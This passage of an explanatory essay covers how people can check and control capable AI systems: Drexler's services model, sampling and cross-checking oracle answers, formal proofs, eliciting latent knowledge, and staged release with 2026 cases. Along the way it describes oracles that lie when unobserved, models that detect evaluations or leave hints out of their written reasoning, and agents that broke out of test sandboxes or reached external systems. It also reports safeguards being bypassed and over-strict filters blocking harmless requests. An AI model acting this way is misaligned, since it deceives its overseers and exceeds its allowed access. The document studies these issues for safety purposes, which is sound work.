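In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption behind much of this debate that a superintelligent system would work like a single mind with goals. He expects a growing collection of AI services instead. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do nearly everything a general agent could. AI research could speed up in the same way without any one system rewriting itself.

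Someone who wanted a bridge might get several designs from one service, have another service test them, and choose between the results. Gwern summarises Drexler as predicting that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

Many of these services would act without asking, since a translation service doesn't need approval for each sentence. The arrangement's safety depends more on the limits on each task than on a person's consent to each step. Drexler's model therefore still works without the insurance firm's reviewers, as long as the system can only settle claims. The model would be harder to defend if firms found that one system with a broad goal, such as "run the company profitably", worked better than many services coordinated by people.

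In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes legal restrictions on systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, rather than leaving the choice between tools and agents to the market. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, which means paying for the harm their systems cause even if nobody was careless. Systems that clearly lacked one of the three traits would face lighter rules. He would also cap the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

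Strict liability, like the last row of the insurance table, makes the firm count losses that would otherwise fall on other people. It deters less when the possible harm exceeds what the firm could pay, so preventing the most serious harms depends more on a legal limit on the systems themselves.

Competition between countries makes such a law hard to sustain. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that a country that slows down alone acts against its economic and military interests. They call harmonised international standards "an elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target". They also think a large accident or credible near miss could change public opinion enough to make further development politically or commercially infeasible.

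Another reason to keep tools is that advice may already provide most of the benefit of an agent. Amdahl's law also implies that removing human approval saves little time when another step takes much longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system designs a drug in one day, a committee takes a week to approve the design for testing, and clinical trials take six years. Removing the committee would shorten the process by about 0.3%. Genewein and colleagues observe that experiments limit scientific progress in this way, because a faster computer doesn't speed up a chemical reaction. Replacing an adviser with an agent would probably gain little in drug development, but a great deal in trading or in defending a network against a fast attack.

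### What had happened by late 2026

After several years of chat assistants that mostly left users to act for themselves, companies turned to agents. One online directory listed more than 2,000 agents by early 2026, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026).

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

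The change has been much faster inside AI companies. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how carefully people checked the code. A programmer who reads every line before accepting it is still using the model partly as a tool.

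People also remain involved in long tasks. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes agents as having substantial deficiencies, and says that besides correcting errors, people supply preferences and expertise and adapt the work when requirements change. In those cases, a firm that removed the human step to save time would get worse work.

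These events fit Gwern's commercial argument best. Developers gave models more ways to act because customers wanted finished work, and they did so gradually, much as the commenter on Armstrong's post had feared. Gwern's capability argument has some support too, since developers now routinely train models by rewarding them for completing tasks. The events provide little evidence for or against Armstrong's argument, because developers already had reasons to build agents without a model recommending it.

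Karnofsky was right that a very general AI system could work as a tool, and that developers would improve it by running it and studying the results. He expected them to add automation once experience showed that it was safe. Genewein and colleagues think the 2026 incidents in which agents under test reached external systems are probably not isolated bugs, which suggests that developers have sometimes added automation before experience showed it was safe.

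They also expect the pressure to reduce human involvement to grow. As AI makes other cognitive work cheap, the tasks that still need people become economic bottlenecks, and firms gain more by automating them. At the insurance firm, review was a small part of the time spent on each claim when a clerk took an hour to process it. Once AI took over the clerk's work, review made up almost all of that time, even though it took as long as before.

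## Checking answers as the system outgrows its users

At the insurance firm, attentive reviewers caught three-quarters of the AI system's errors because they knew how to assess a claim themselves. If a system starts to answer questions that its users couldn't answer, reviewers may miss errors even when they look closely and don't defer to the system.

Some answers stay easy to check as the system becomes more capable. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A user could catch a wrong answer to this question even from an oracle vastly more intelligent than they are.

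Most questions have answers that are harder to check. If an oracle claims that a compound kills a bacterium, somebody has to run an experiment. If it forecasts that a school exercise programme will reduce heart disease in 30 years, the check takes 30 years. If it describes what would have happened without the programme, nobody can check that directly. How much control people keep therefore depends on both what they ask and how capable the oracle is.

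### Testing a random sample

Armstrong suggests a simple test in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. The users ask only questions they could solve themselves given enough time, then exhaustively check perhaps a thousand of the answers. He thinks this would give a pretty good estimate of how trustworthy the oracle is, no matter how many questions they asked.

If a fraction *p* of all the answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a thousand randomly chosen ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. If all thousand are correct, the average error rate is therefore below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, whether the oracle has answered a hundred thousand questions or ten million.

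An oracle that lies once in 100,000 answers would still pass the 1,000-answer test with probability 0.99999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 99%. Over a million questions it would tell about ten lies, and it might save them for the ten decisions that matter most to it. Users would need to check about 300,000 answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. They would do better to check every answer that decides something important and a sample of the rest.

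Armstrong insists that the users choose the sample after the oracle has answered. Suppose an oracle lies in 10% of its ordinary answers but never when it recognises a test. If its users write a thousand test questions and it recognises them all, they will find no lies. If they instead draw a thousand of its ordinary answers once it can no longer change them, they will find about a hundred lies. This is already a practical concern, since Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems can detect when somebody is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

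Drawing the sample after the oracle has answered may also deter lying. Suppose the users check a share *s* of the answers, and the oracle gains *g* from a lie that they miss and loses *L* from one that they catch. The oracle gains on average from lying if (1 − *s*)*g* is greater than *sL*. If the users check 1% of answers, the loss has to be at least 99 times the gain to deter the oracle. The loss might be large enough to deter small lies, but probably not a lie that would get the oracle out of the box.

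The test depends on the rule that people must be able to solve every question, which is also its most demanding requirement. If the users mixed in questions they couldn't solve, the oracle could answer the solvable ones honestly and lie on the others, and the late draw wouldn't help. If they keep to the rule, the oracle can only save them time. Checking also gets slower as the questions get harder. A thousand checks would take one expert about 20 years at a week per answer, and a thousand years at a year per answer.

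### Comparing several oracles

Another of Armstrong's checks is to compare the answers of several oracles that can't communicate. This exposes lies better when there are more possible wrong answers. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two lying oracles will always agree. If Alice asks which of 20 companies will do best, and two lying oracles each pick at random from the 19 wrong ones, they will agree one time in 19. If the answer is a nine-digit number, they will almost never agree. Comparison is therefore weakest for very short answers, which limit an oracle's influence in other ways.

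Real oracles wouldn't pick their lies at random. Two copies of one model would probably tell the same lie, and two oracles that both wanted the ministry to buy more computers would know roughly which lie to tell. Armstrong therefore wants quite different oracles that have different motives and don't know each other's. He thinks this is one of the few cases where it is useful to restrict what an oracle learns, because an oracle that knows nothing about the others can't easily predict their lies.

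Different oracles can also make the same honest mistake, particularly if their developers trained them on the same records. A disagreement is more informative than an agreement because it proves that at least one oracle is wrong. Users can't tell from the disagreement which one it is, but they know which answers to check first.

### Mathematics as the best case

Mathematics gives people their best chance of checking a machine that is better than they are at the subject. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* treats computer algebra systems, programs that solve equations and simplify formulas, as primitive oracles for mathematics. These programs usually give answers without proofs, and the answers can be wrong. For example, a program that simplifies √(*x*²) to *x* is wrong whenever *x* is negative. A theorem prover checks that each step of an argument follows from stated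 axioms. The paper recommends connecting the two kinds of program so that the answers come with proofs.

Writing a proof for a theorem prover used to be harder, in many cases, than doing the most rigorous ordinary mathematics, so people mostly used these programs to verify critical software and hardware. AI has since made writing these proofs much quicker. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

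Without a formal proof, checking depends on experts, who are slow and sometimes disagree with the developer. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that for such problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were likely correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports. In August OpenAI released ten further results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that each came with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a machine can recheck.

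### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released far more results on 6 October 2026, but this time only some had formal proofs. It published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The claims included proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture (an important statement about which problems computers can solve even approximately) and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

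In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI mentions formal proofs in Lean for "many" of the results and promises more. About 42% of the main results have such proofs, according to the repository figure cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a construction from it. None of the three had a Lean proof. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit.

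Mathematicians have made slow progress with the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told New Scientist that of the 30 manuscripts he looked at in his field, number theory, only seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some papers are too badly written to check. A mathematician's account in Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

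The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), argues that the model must be fairly good at verifying its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few mistakes have appeared. The scarcity of known mistakes is reasonable evidence about the famous results, which attract the most readers. It is much weaker evidence about a result that only a handful of specialists could follow, because readers who give up partway through can't tell whether the rest is correct.

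Three withdrawals out of 722 isn't an error rate either, because nobody chose at random which manuscripts to check. Armstrong's test could produce an error rate. If each family has one main result, about 216 of the 372 main results lack a formal proof. Mathematicians could completely check a random 60 of those. If they found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 216 were wrong. That would take a lot of expert time, but it would reveal more about the collection than checking the 60 papers that looked most interesting.

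### What a proof checker settles

When Lean accepts a complete proof, it has checked that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the stated definitions and axioms. The checker doesn't need to be as capable as whoever wrote the proof, and it works the same way on a proof of ten lines or a million. Of the kinds of checks discussed here, this one remains the most reliable as the oracle improves.

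However, the theorem in Lean may differ from the one people had in mind. Suppose an oracle proves that a hospital's software never gives two patients the same bed, but the formal statement covers only bookings made at different times. The proof is valid, but two bookings made at the same time could still clash. Lean's conventions can also cause mistranslations. Its main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula can mean something different there than in a textbook.

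A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge studied OpenAI's Navier-Stokes solution and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But anyone who studied the paper because Lean had verified the result was reading an argument Lean hadn't checked.

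Even a correctly translated theorem may not answer the question that made it interesting. In late October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. Proving this is part of another famous problem. Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit calls the claim "extremely misleading" in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He points out that the official description of the problem excludes "weak existence", which roughly means showing that a series of approximations has some limit without showing that the limit has the properties physicists need. He thinks OpenAI proved only weak existence.

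A committee of five physicists had kept the 1,147-page proof private while it checked the claim. When the committee published the material and its assessments, Woit wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the assessments of the central result mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the claims in ordinary language. His objection concerns whether those claims meet the official terms of the problem, which Lean can't determine. Specialists have to judge that, but they only need to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is far easier than following the whole proof.

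### Experiments and long waits

Outside mathematics, the closest thing to a proof checker is an experiment. If an oracle designs a drug to lower blood pressure, a trial can show whether it does, even if nobody understands how the oracle found the drug.

But a trial measures only what its designers chose to measure, in the people who took part. If the drug kills one person in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 volunteers has a 74% chance of including nobody who would die from it. With an ordinary drug, a flaw like this gets through by bad luck, but an oracle that wanted to do harm and could predict how doctors run trials might look for a drug with that kind of flaw. Experiments therefore remain a good way to check whether a design does what it should, but they become less reliable for checking what else it does.

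Some forecasts take so long to check that the result comes too late to be useful. If a ministry asks an oracle 50 questions about the next 30 years, it will not learn how good the answers were until the 2050s, when the developers will have replaced that oracle many times.

The ministry could check short forecasts instead, but an oracle that correctly predicts next winter may still be wrong about the next generation, or may be honest only when a lie would soon be discovered. The ministry could also have the developers train an oracle on records that stop in 1996 and ask it about the following 30 years. Its answers could be checked immediately, but the test is valid only if no later information has slipped into the records. It also shows only how well the method would have worked over one past period, which may have been easier to predict than the period ahead.

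### Eliciting latent knowledge

When nobody can check a system's answer, people would at least like to know whether it matches what the system has worked out. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the difficulty of finding this out.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor may have computed that the diamond is gone, because that helps it forecast what happens later, but the picture it predicts still shows a diamond. The owners therefore train another part of the system, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can train the reporter only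 on cases where they know the answer.

A reporter can do well in training in at least two ways. It can translate what the predictor has computed, or it can work out what a person watching the camera would believe. As long as that person would be right, both methods give the same answer and earn the same score. But when the thief puts up the photograph, the translator answers "no" and the other reporter answers "yes".

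A random test wouldn't tell the two reporters apart, because the owners can score only the cases they understand. More training data doesn't solve the problem either. If the owners added cases in which an expert spotted a trick that an ordinary viewer would miss, a reporter could fit those too by predicting what the expert would believe. Christiano and his colleagues considered a series of training methods and found a possible way for each to fail. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so these failures don't show that a real model would learn to imitate its users.

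LawZero's Scientist AI is partly an attempt to avoid this problem, because its training data separate claims from facts. Bengio and colleagues accept that the wording of the data isn't enough. The broader pattern of evidence also has to connect a sentence like "the diamond is there" to the diamond itself. Otherwise, the network could use the sentence to mean what guards usually believe.

Experiments on small models are somewhat encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, then trained simple classifiers to find the correct answer in the models' internal activity. On a measure of how well a classifier separates true statements from false ones, the best method recovered 89% of the difference between the truthful and untruthful cases,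 and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. But the researchers had created the errors and knew all the correct answers. They could not score a classifier this way if a model's internal activity contained an answer that nobody knew.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer an easier way to find out what they computed. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In most of these cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer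 but no mention of the hint that prompted it.

These models date from early 2025, and they could often answer the questions without much reasoning. Written reasoning appears to be more reliable when a model needs it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) found that a model has much more difficulty hiding what it is doing when the task is too hard for it to do without writing out the steps. But a more capable model can do more without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may be reliable for fewer tasks.

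Blandfort and Pawar found that models are also poor at describing themselves in general. If developers reward reasoning that looks good to a reader, they give the model the same incentive to please in its reasoning as in its answers.

Outsiders often can't read a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released its 372 families of mathematical results, it published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten. This hardly affects whether people can trust a result with a formal proof, since Lean checks the proof however the model found it. But the reasoning might be almost the only thing people could examine when judging a 30-year forecast.

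### What no general procedure can decide

Instead of checking answers one at a time, developers might hope to check the oracle itself, using a program that examines other programs and determines whether they will cause harm. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no such program can be right about every program and every input. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for all programs. The argument runs as follows:

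1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can always tell whether a program will cause harm.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
3. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off so that this does no damage, and then does something harmful.
4. The new program causes harm if *T* stops, and never gets to the harmful part if *T* runs forever.
5. By examining the new program, Harm would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Since no procedure can do that for every *T* and *I*, Harm cannot exist.

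A procedure that sometimes answers "don't know" could still be right whenever it gives a verdict, as with the similar result in *Pandora's Toolbox*.

Developers also need a verdict only on the oracle they have built, not on every program, and they can build it in a way that makes the proof easier. For example, nobody needs to solve the halting problem to know that a program stops if it performs at most a million steps and then prints "yes", "no" or "undetermined". A neural network that does a fixed number of calculations for each answer is similar in this respect, although it is far larger.

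The harder part would be stating formally what counts as harm. Engineers already use theorem provers to verify critical software, and they might well prove that an oracle's output code can release only those three words. To prove that a "yes" will never lead to harm, they would also need a formal description of its readers and of what those readers will do next.

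## Releasing a system in stages

Developers can't predict what every reader of an oracle's answers will do, but they can choose who reads them. Suppose an engineer and a blackmailer both ask an oracle whether a hospital's booking page has a security flaw. Both get the same true answer, which the engineer uses to repair the flaw and the blackmailer uses to lock the patient records. A narrow answer channel, consequence-invariant training and a proof checker would all fail to prevent the attack, because the oracle worked as its designers intended.

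*Staged release* means giving more people access to a system, or loosening its limits, in steps as evidence about it comes in. Developers restrict who may ask questions and what they may ask while finding out how much harm the answers could do.

### How much an answer helps

Some of the most direct evidence on whether an AI can cause harm through its answers alone comes from biology. In a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, access to AI models made no significant difference to the main outcome.

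This is reassuring, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If it split the novices evenly and a model doubled their success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that by April 2026 SecureBio considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 able to help with practical problems in virology "above expert level". Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

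Experts may gain more than novices do, because a trained team may lack only one fact, while a novice who can't handle a pipette may get little from a correct protocol. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment, not a trial result, but it is compatible with what Hong and colleagues found.

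The evidence is clearer in cybersecurity, where a computer can quickly show whether an attack works. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that became public between June and August 2026. The model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It may have used tools in the test, but a working attack is text, so an oracle could print one and leave the user to run it.

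### Five steps

A cautious developer might widen access in this order:

| Step | Who has access | What the developer can learn | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | What the system can do, and whether it keeps to its limits | Yes, unless somebody steals a copy |
| Selected testers | A few outside specialists | How easily experts get past the safeguards | Yes, by closing accounts |
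| Vetted users | People and organisations that pass a check | How useful it is in real work, and which harmless requests it blocks | Yes, by closing accounts |
| General access | Anyone with an account | Rare misuse, and uses nobody expected | Yes, though many people may depend on it by then |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy | Whatever outsiders discover and choose to report | No |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained network, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. At the earlier steps, the developer can withdraw access but can't take back answers the model has already given. If the blackmailer has learned about the hospital's flaw, he will still know about it after the developer closes his account.

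Developers also learn little about rare misuse from the early steps. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a system for a serious attack. A group of 1,000 users chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, and vetting should make the chance smaller. A service with ten million users would have about 100 such people. A clean record among vetted users is therefore weak evidence that general access would be safe, so developers also need testers who deliberately try to misuse the system.

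### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in four sizes over nine months. The size of a model is its number of parameters, which include its weights:

- February: 124 million parameters
- May: 355 million
- August: 774 million
- November: 1.5 billion

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and produce abusive posts automatically. Releasing the sizes separately gave OpenAI time to study each one before deciding about the next, and gave the public time to become more suspicious of what they read.

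Four outside institutions studied the model during the delay. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain picked the most readable fake news articles the model had written and asked people to judge them. People found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two largest versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without the hand-picking also found a smaller gap between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones, which was some evidence that the final release would add little to the risk.

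OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy. In practice, a detector that accurate would still raise many false alarms where machine-written text is rare. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of the posts on a forum, and the detector were right 95% of the time about both human and machine posts, about five in six of the posts it flagged would be human-written.

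By November OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse". A few people on public forums had discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical skill, and interest had fallen by mid-May. The fear that amateurs would quickly flood the internet with GPT-2's text therefore didn't come true during those nine months. This evidence couldn't rule out misuse by governments and skilled criminals, because they don't plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

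Students at the Technical University of Munich and Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided not to publish his version, but the Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it could. OpenAI concluded that secrecy would no longer work for GPT-2, since motivated people could reproduce the results.

### Structured access

Each release of GPT-2 was permanent, because users downloaded the weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that developers should instead keep the model on their own computers and let people use it remotely. He compares this to laboratories that print DNA for customers. The laboratory keeps the machine and can check each order for anything that might go into a weapon.

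Structured access needs two kinds of control. *Use controls* govern who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer might refuse access to anyone who wants to use a language model for medical diagnosis. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop people from removing those limits or building a copy without them. A user who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer trained it not to do.

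Shevlane doubts that publishing only the harmless part of a technology works. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it. A developer who offers a model through a cloud service can instead allow some requests, refuse others and change the rules later.

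*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) includes the same distinctions in a wider scheme of six levels of access, from fully closed through staged, hosted, cloud-based and downloadable to fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study and harder for the developer to control. Staged release can also fail, as when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to release the weights later, and the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman warns that a developer can't fully monitor whether approved users share their screens or passwords, though she still considers vetting a useful barrier.

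### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. In June it decided to expand the scheme to about 200 organisations (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Anthropic said at the time that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber capabilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. Such safeguards would have to stop attackers without blocking legitimate work.

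Anthropic nevertheless released a model of this class to everyone on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. When Fable 5 users ask about certain risky topics, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards removed, and only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards strict enough to block some harmless requests, which seems to be how it dealt with the shortage of good ones. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

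Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and for the 5.2 versions, released on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, they have become more precise, but the fall in blocks doesn't show this by itself, because looser safeguards would also block fewer requests.

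In October Anthropic divided vetted access into three tiers, which it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* describes them in more detail:

- *Defense Access* covers work like analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Small teams and individual researchers can apply.
- *Red Team Access* adds simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them. Only organisations can apply, and the review may take weeks.
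- *Specialized Access* is for a few organisations that test systems on which lives or markets depend, such as power grids and aircraft controls. Anthropic reviews these cases with the US government.

Anthropic tested the lower two tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 offensive scenarios. Defense Access blocked 46 of the attempts at some point. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34. A stolen Red Team password could therefore be very valuable to an attacker, which makes Solaiman's worry about shared passwords more serious.

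### How OpenAI has done it

OpenAI has relied more on filtering what the public can ask. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.5 to everyone, although the model seemed nearly as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. The public version was supposed to refuse dangerous cyber requests, while people vetted through a "Trusted Access" programme could make them. Transformer reports that specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found a way past the safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly check the final version.

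Horne's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying users and developers over the following days. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. A few days is enough to notice technical faults but probably not to learn much about misuse, so most of the protection had to come from the limits on cyber requests.

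Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved a model before its public release. GPT-6.1 Astra was planned for October, but it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. About seven weeks after the report, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter default limits on cyber requests. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges these limits hinder some legitimate research and that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. In November, OpenAI introduced a specialised model for authorised researchers. Riley, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as trained to attack only the targets they are allowed to test.

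### Harm before the public has access

Staged release limits the harm users can do, but a system can also do harm while its developer is testing it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an evaluation. Testing a system internally first protects people outside the company only if the test environment is isolated, particularly when the system can take actions.

Early versions may also be the riskiest. Anthropic later ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The improvement suggests that developers learn between releases, but it also means the first vetted organisations received the version most likely to break out.

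These tests may become less informative as models get better at recognising them. Among recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 most often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic accepts that this makes the models' behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result at the internal step could lead the developer to widen access too early.

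### Who gets access first

The organisations that get access first can secure their own systems before other people know what the model can do, and they may gain an advantage over competitors without access. In April, central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried that they were at a disadvantage because Anthropic had limited Mythos to American organisations and AISI. Within the American government, the NSA reportedly had access while CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, did not.

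People left out have a good reason to demand access. Project Glasswing had no Indian members at first, and Nasscom, India's software industry body, reportedly complained to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. Anthropic admitted some Indian organisations in June. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that one Indian email company got access in November and that its chief executive wrote that Mythos security was "now delivered to our customers". The company has not disclosed which tier it is in or which of its staff can use the model.

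The developer doesn't always decide who can use a system. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to withdraw access because of risks to national security. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, had kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, but that the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access. The episode supports Shevlane's claim that cloud access is reversible, and shows that this gives a lot of power to whoever can order the reversal.

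One response is to have somebody neutral choose the early users, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a "staged release board" to do this. A board could admit a wider range of people, and auditors would be less afraid of losing access for publishing unflattering results. It would take some of the decisions away from a company with a product to sell, though it wouldn't remove the concentration of power.

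Shevlane also questions whether giving everyone the model would spread power more evenly. An open model lets each person use it as they like, but gives them no say in how anyone else uses it. People with money, data or legal authority may benefit most. He compares this to handcuffs, which would mainly help the police even if every shop sold them, because the police are the ones allowed to make arrests. Similarly, employees can't use an AI surveillance system to watch their boss. His argument seems weaker for models that find security flaws, because a small hospital could use a good one to protect itself without anybody's permission.

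### When open models catch up

A restriction on one model becomes less useful when someone else publishes the weights of a similar one. The research organisation Epoch AI and the UK's AISI have estimated that open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model V4 in April 2026, it estimated that it was three to six months behind.

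If that lag also applied to cybersecurity, attackers could download a rough equivalent of Mythos Preview between July and October 2026. They could then remove its safeguards, and no developer could cut off their access. These dates are rough because the lag in cybersecurity may differ from the lag in general performance. But they suggest that staged release delays widespread access to a dangerous capability by months rather than preventing it.

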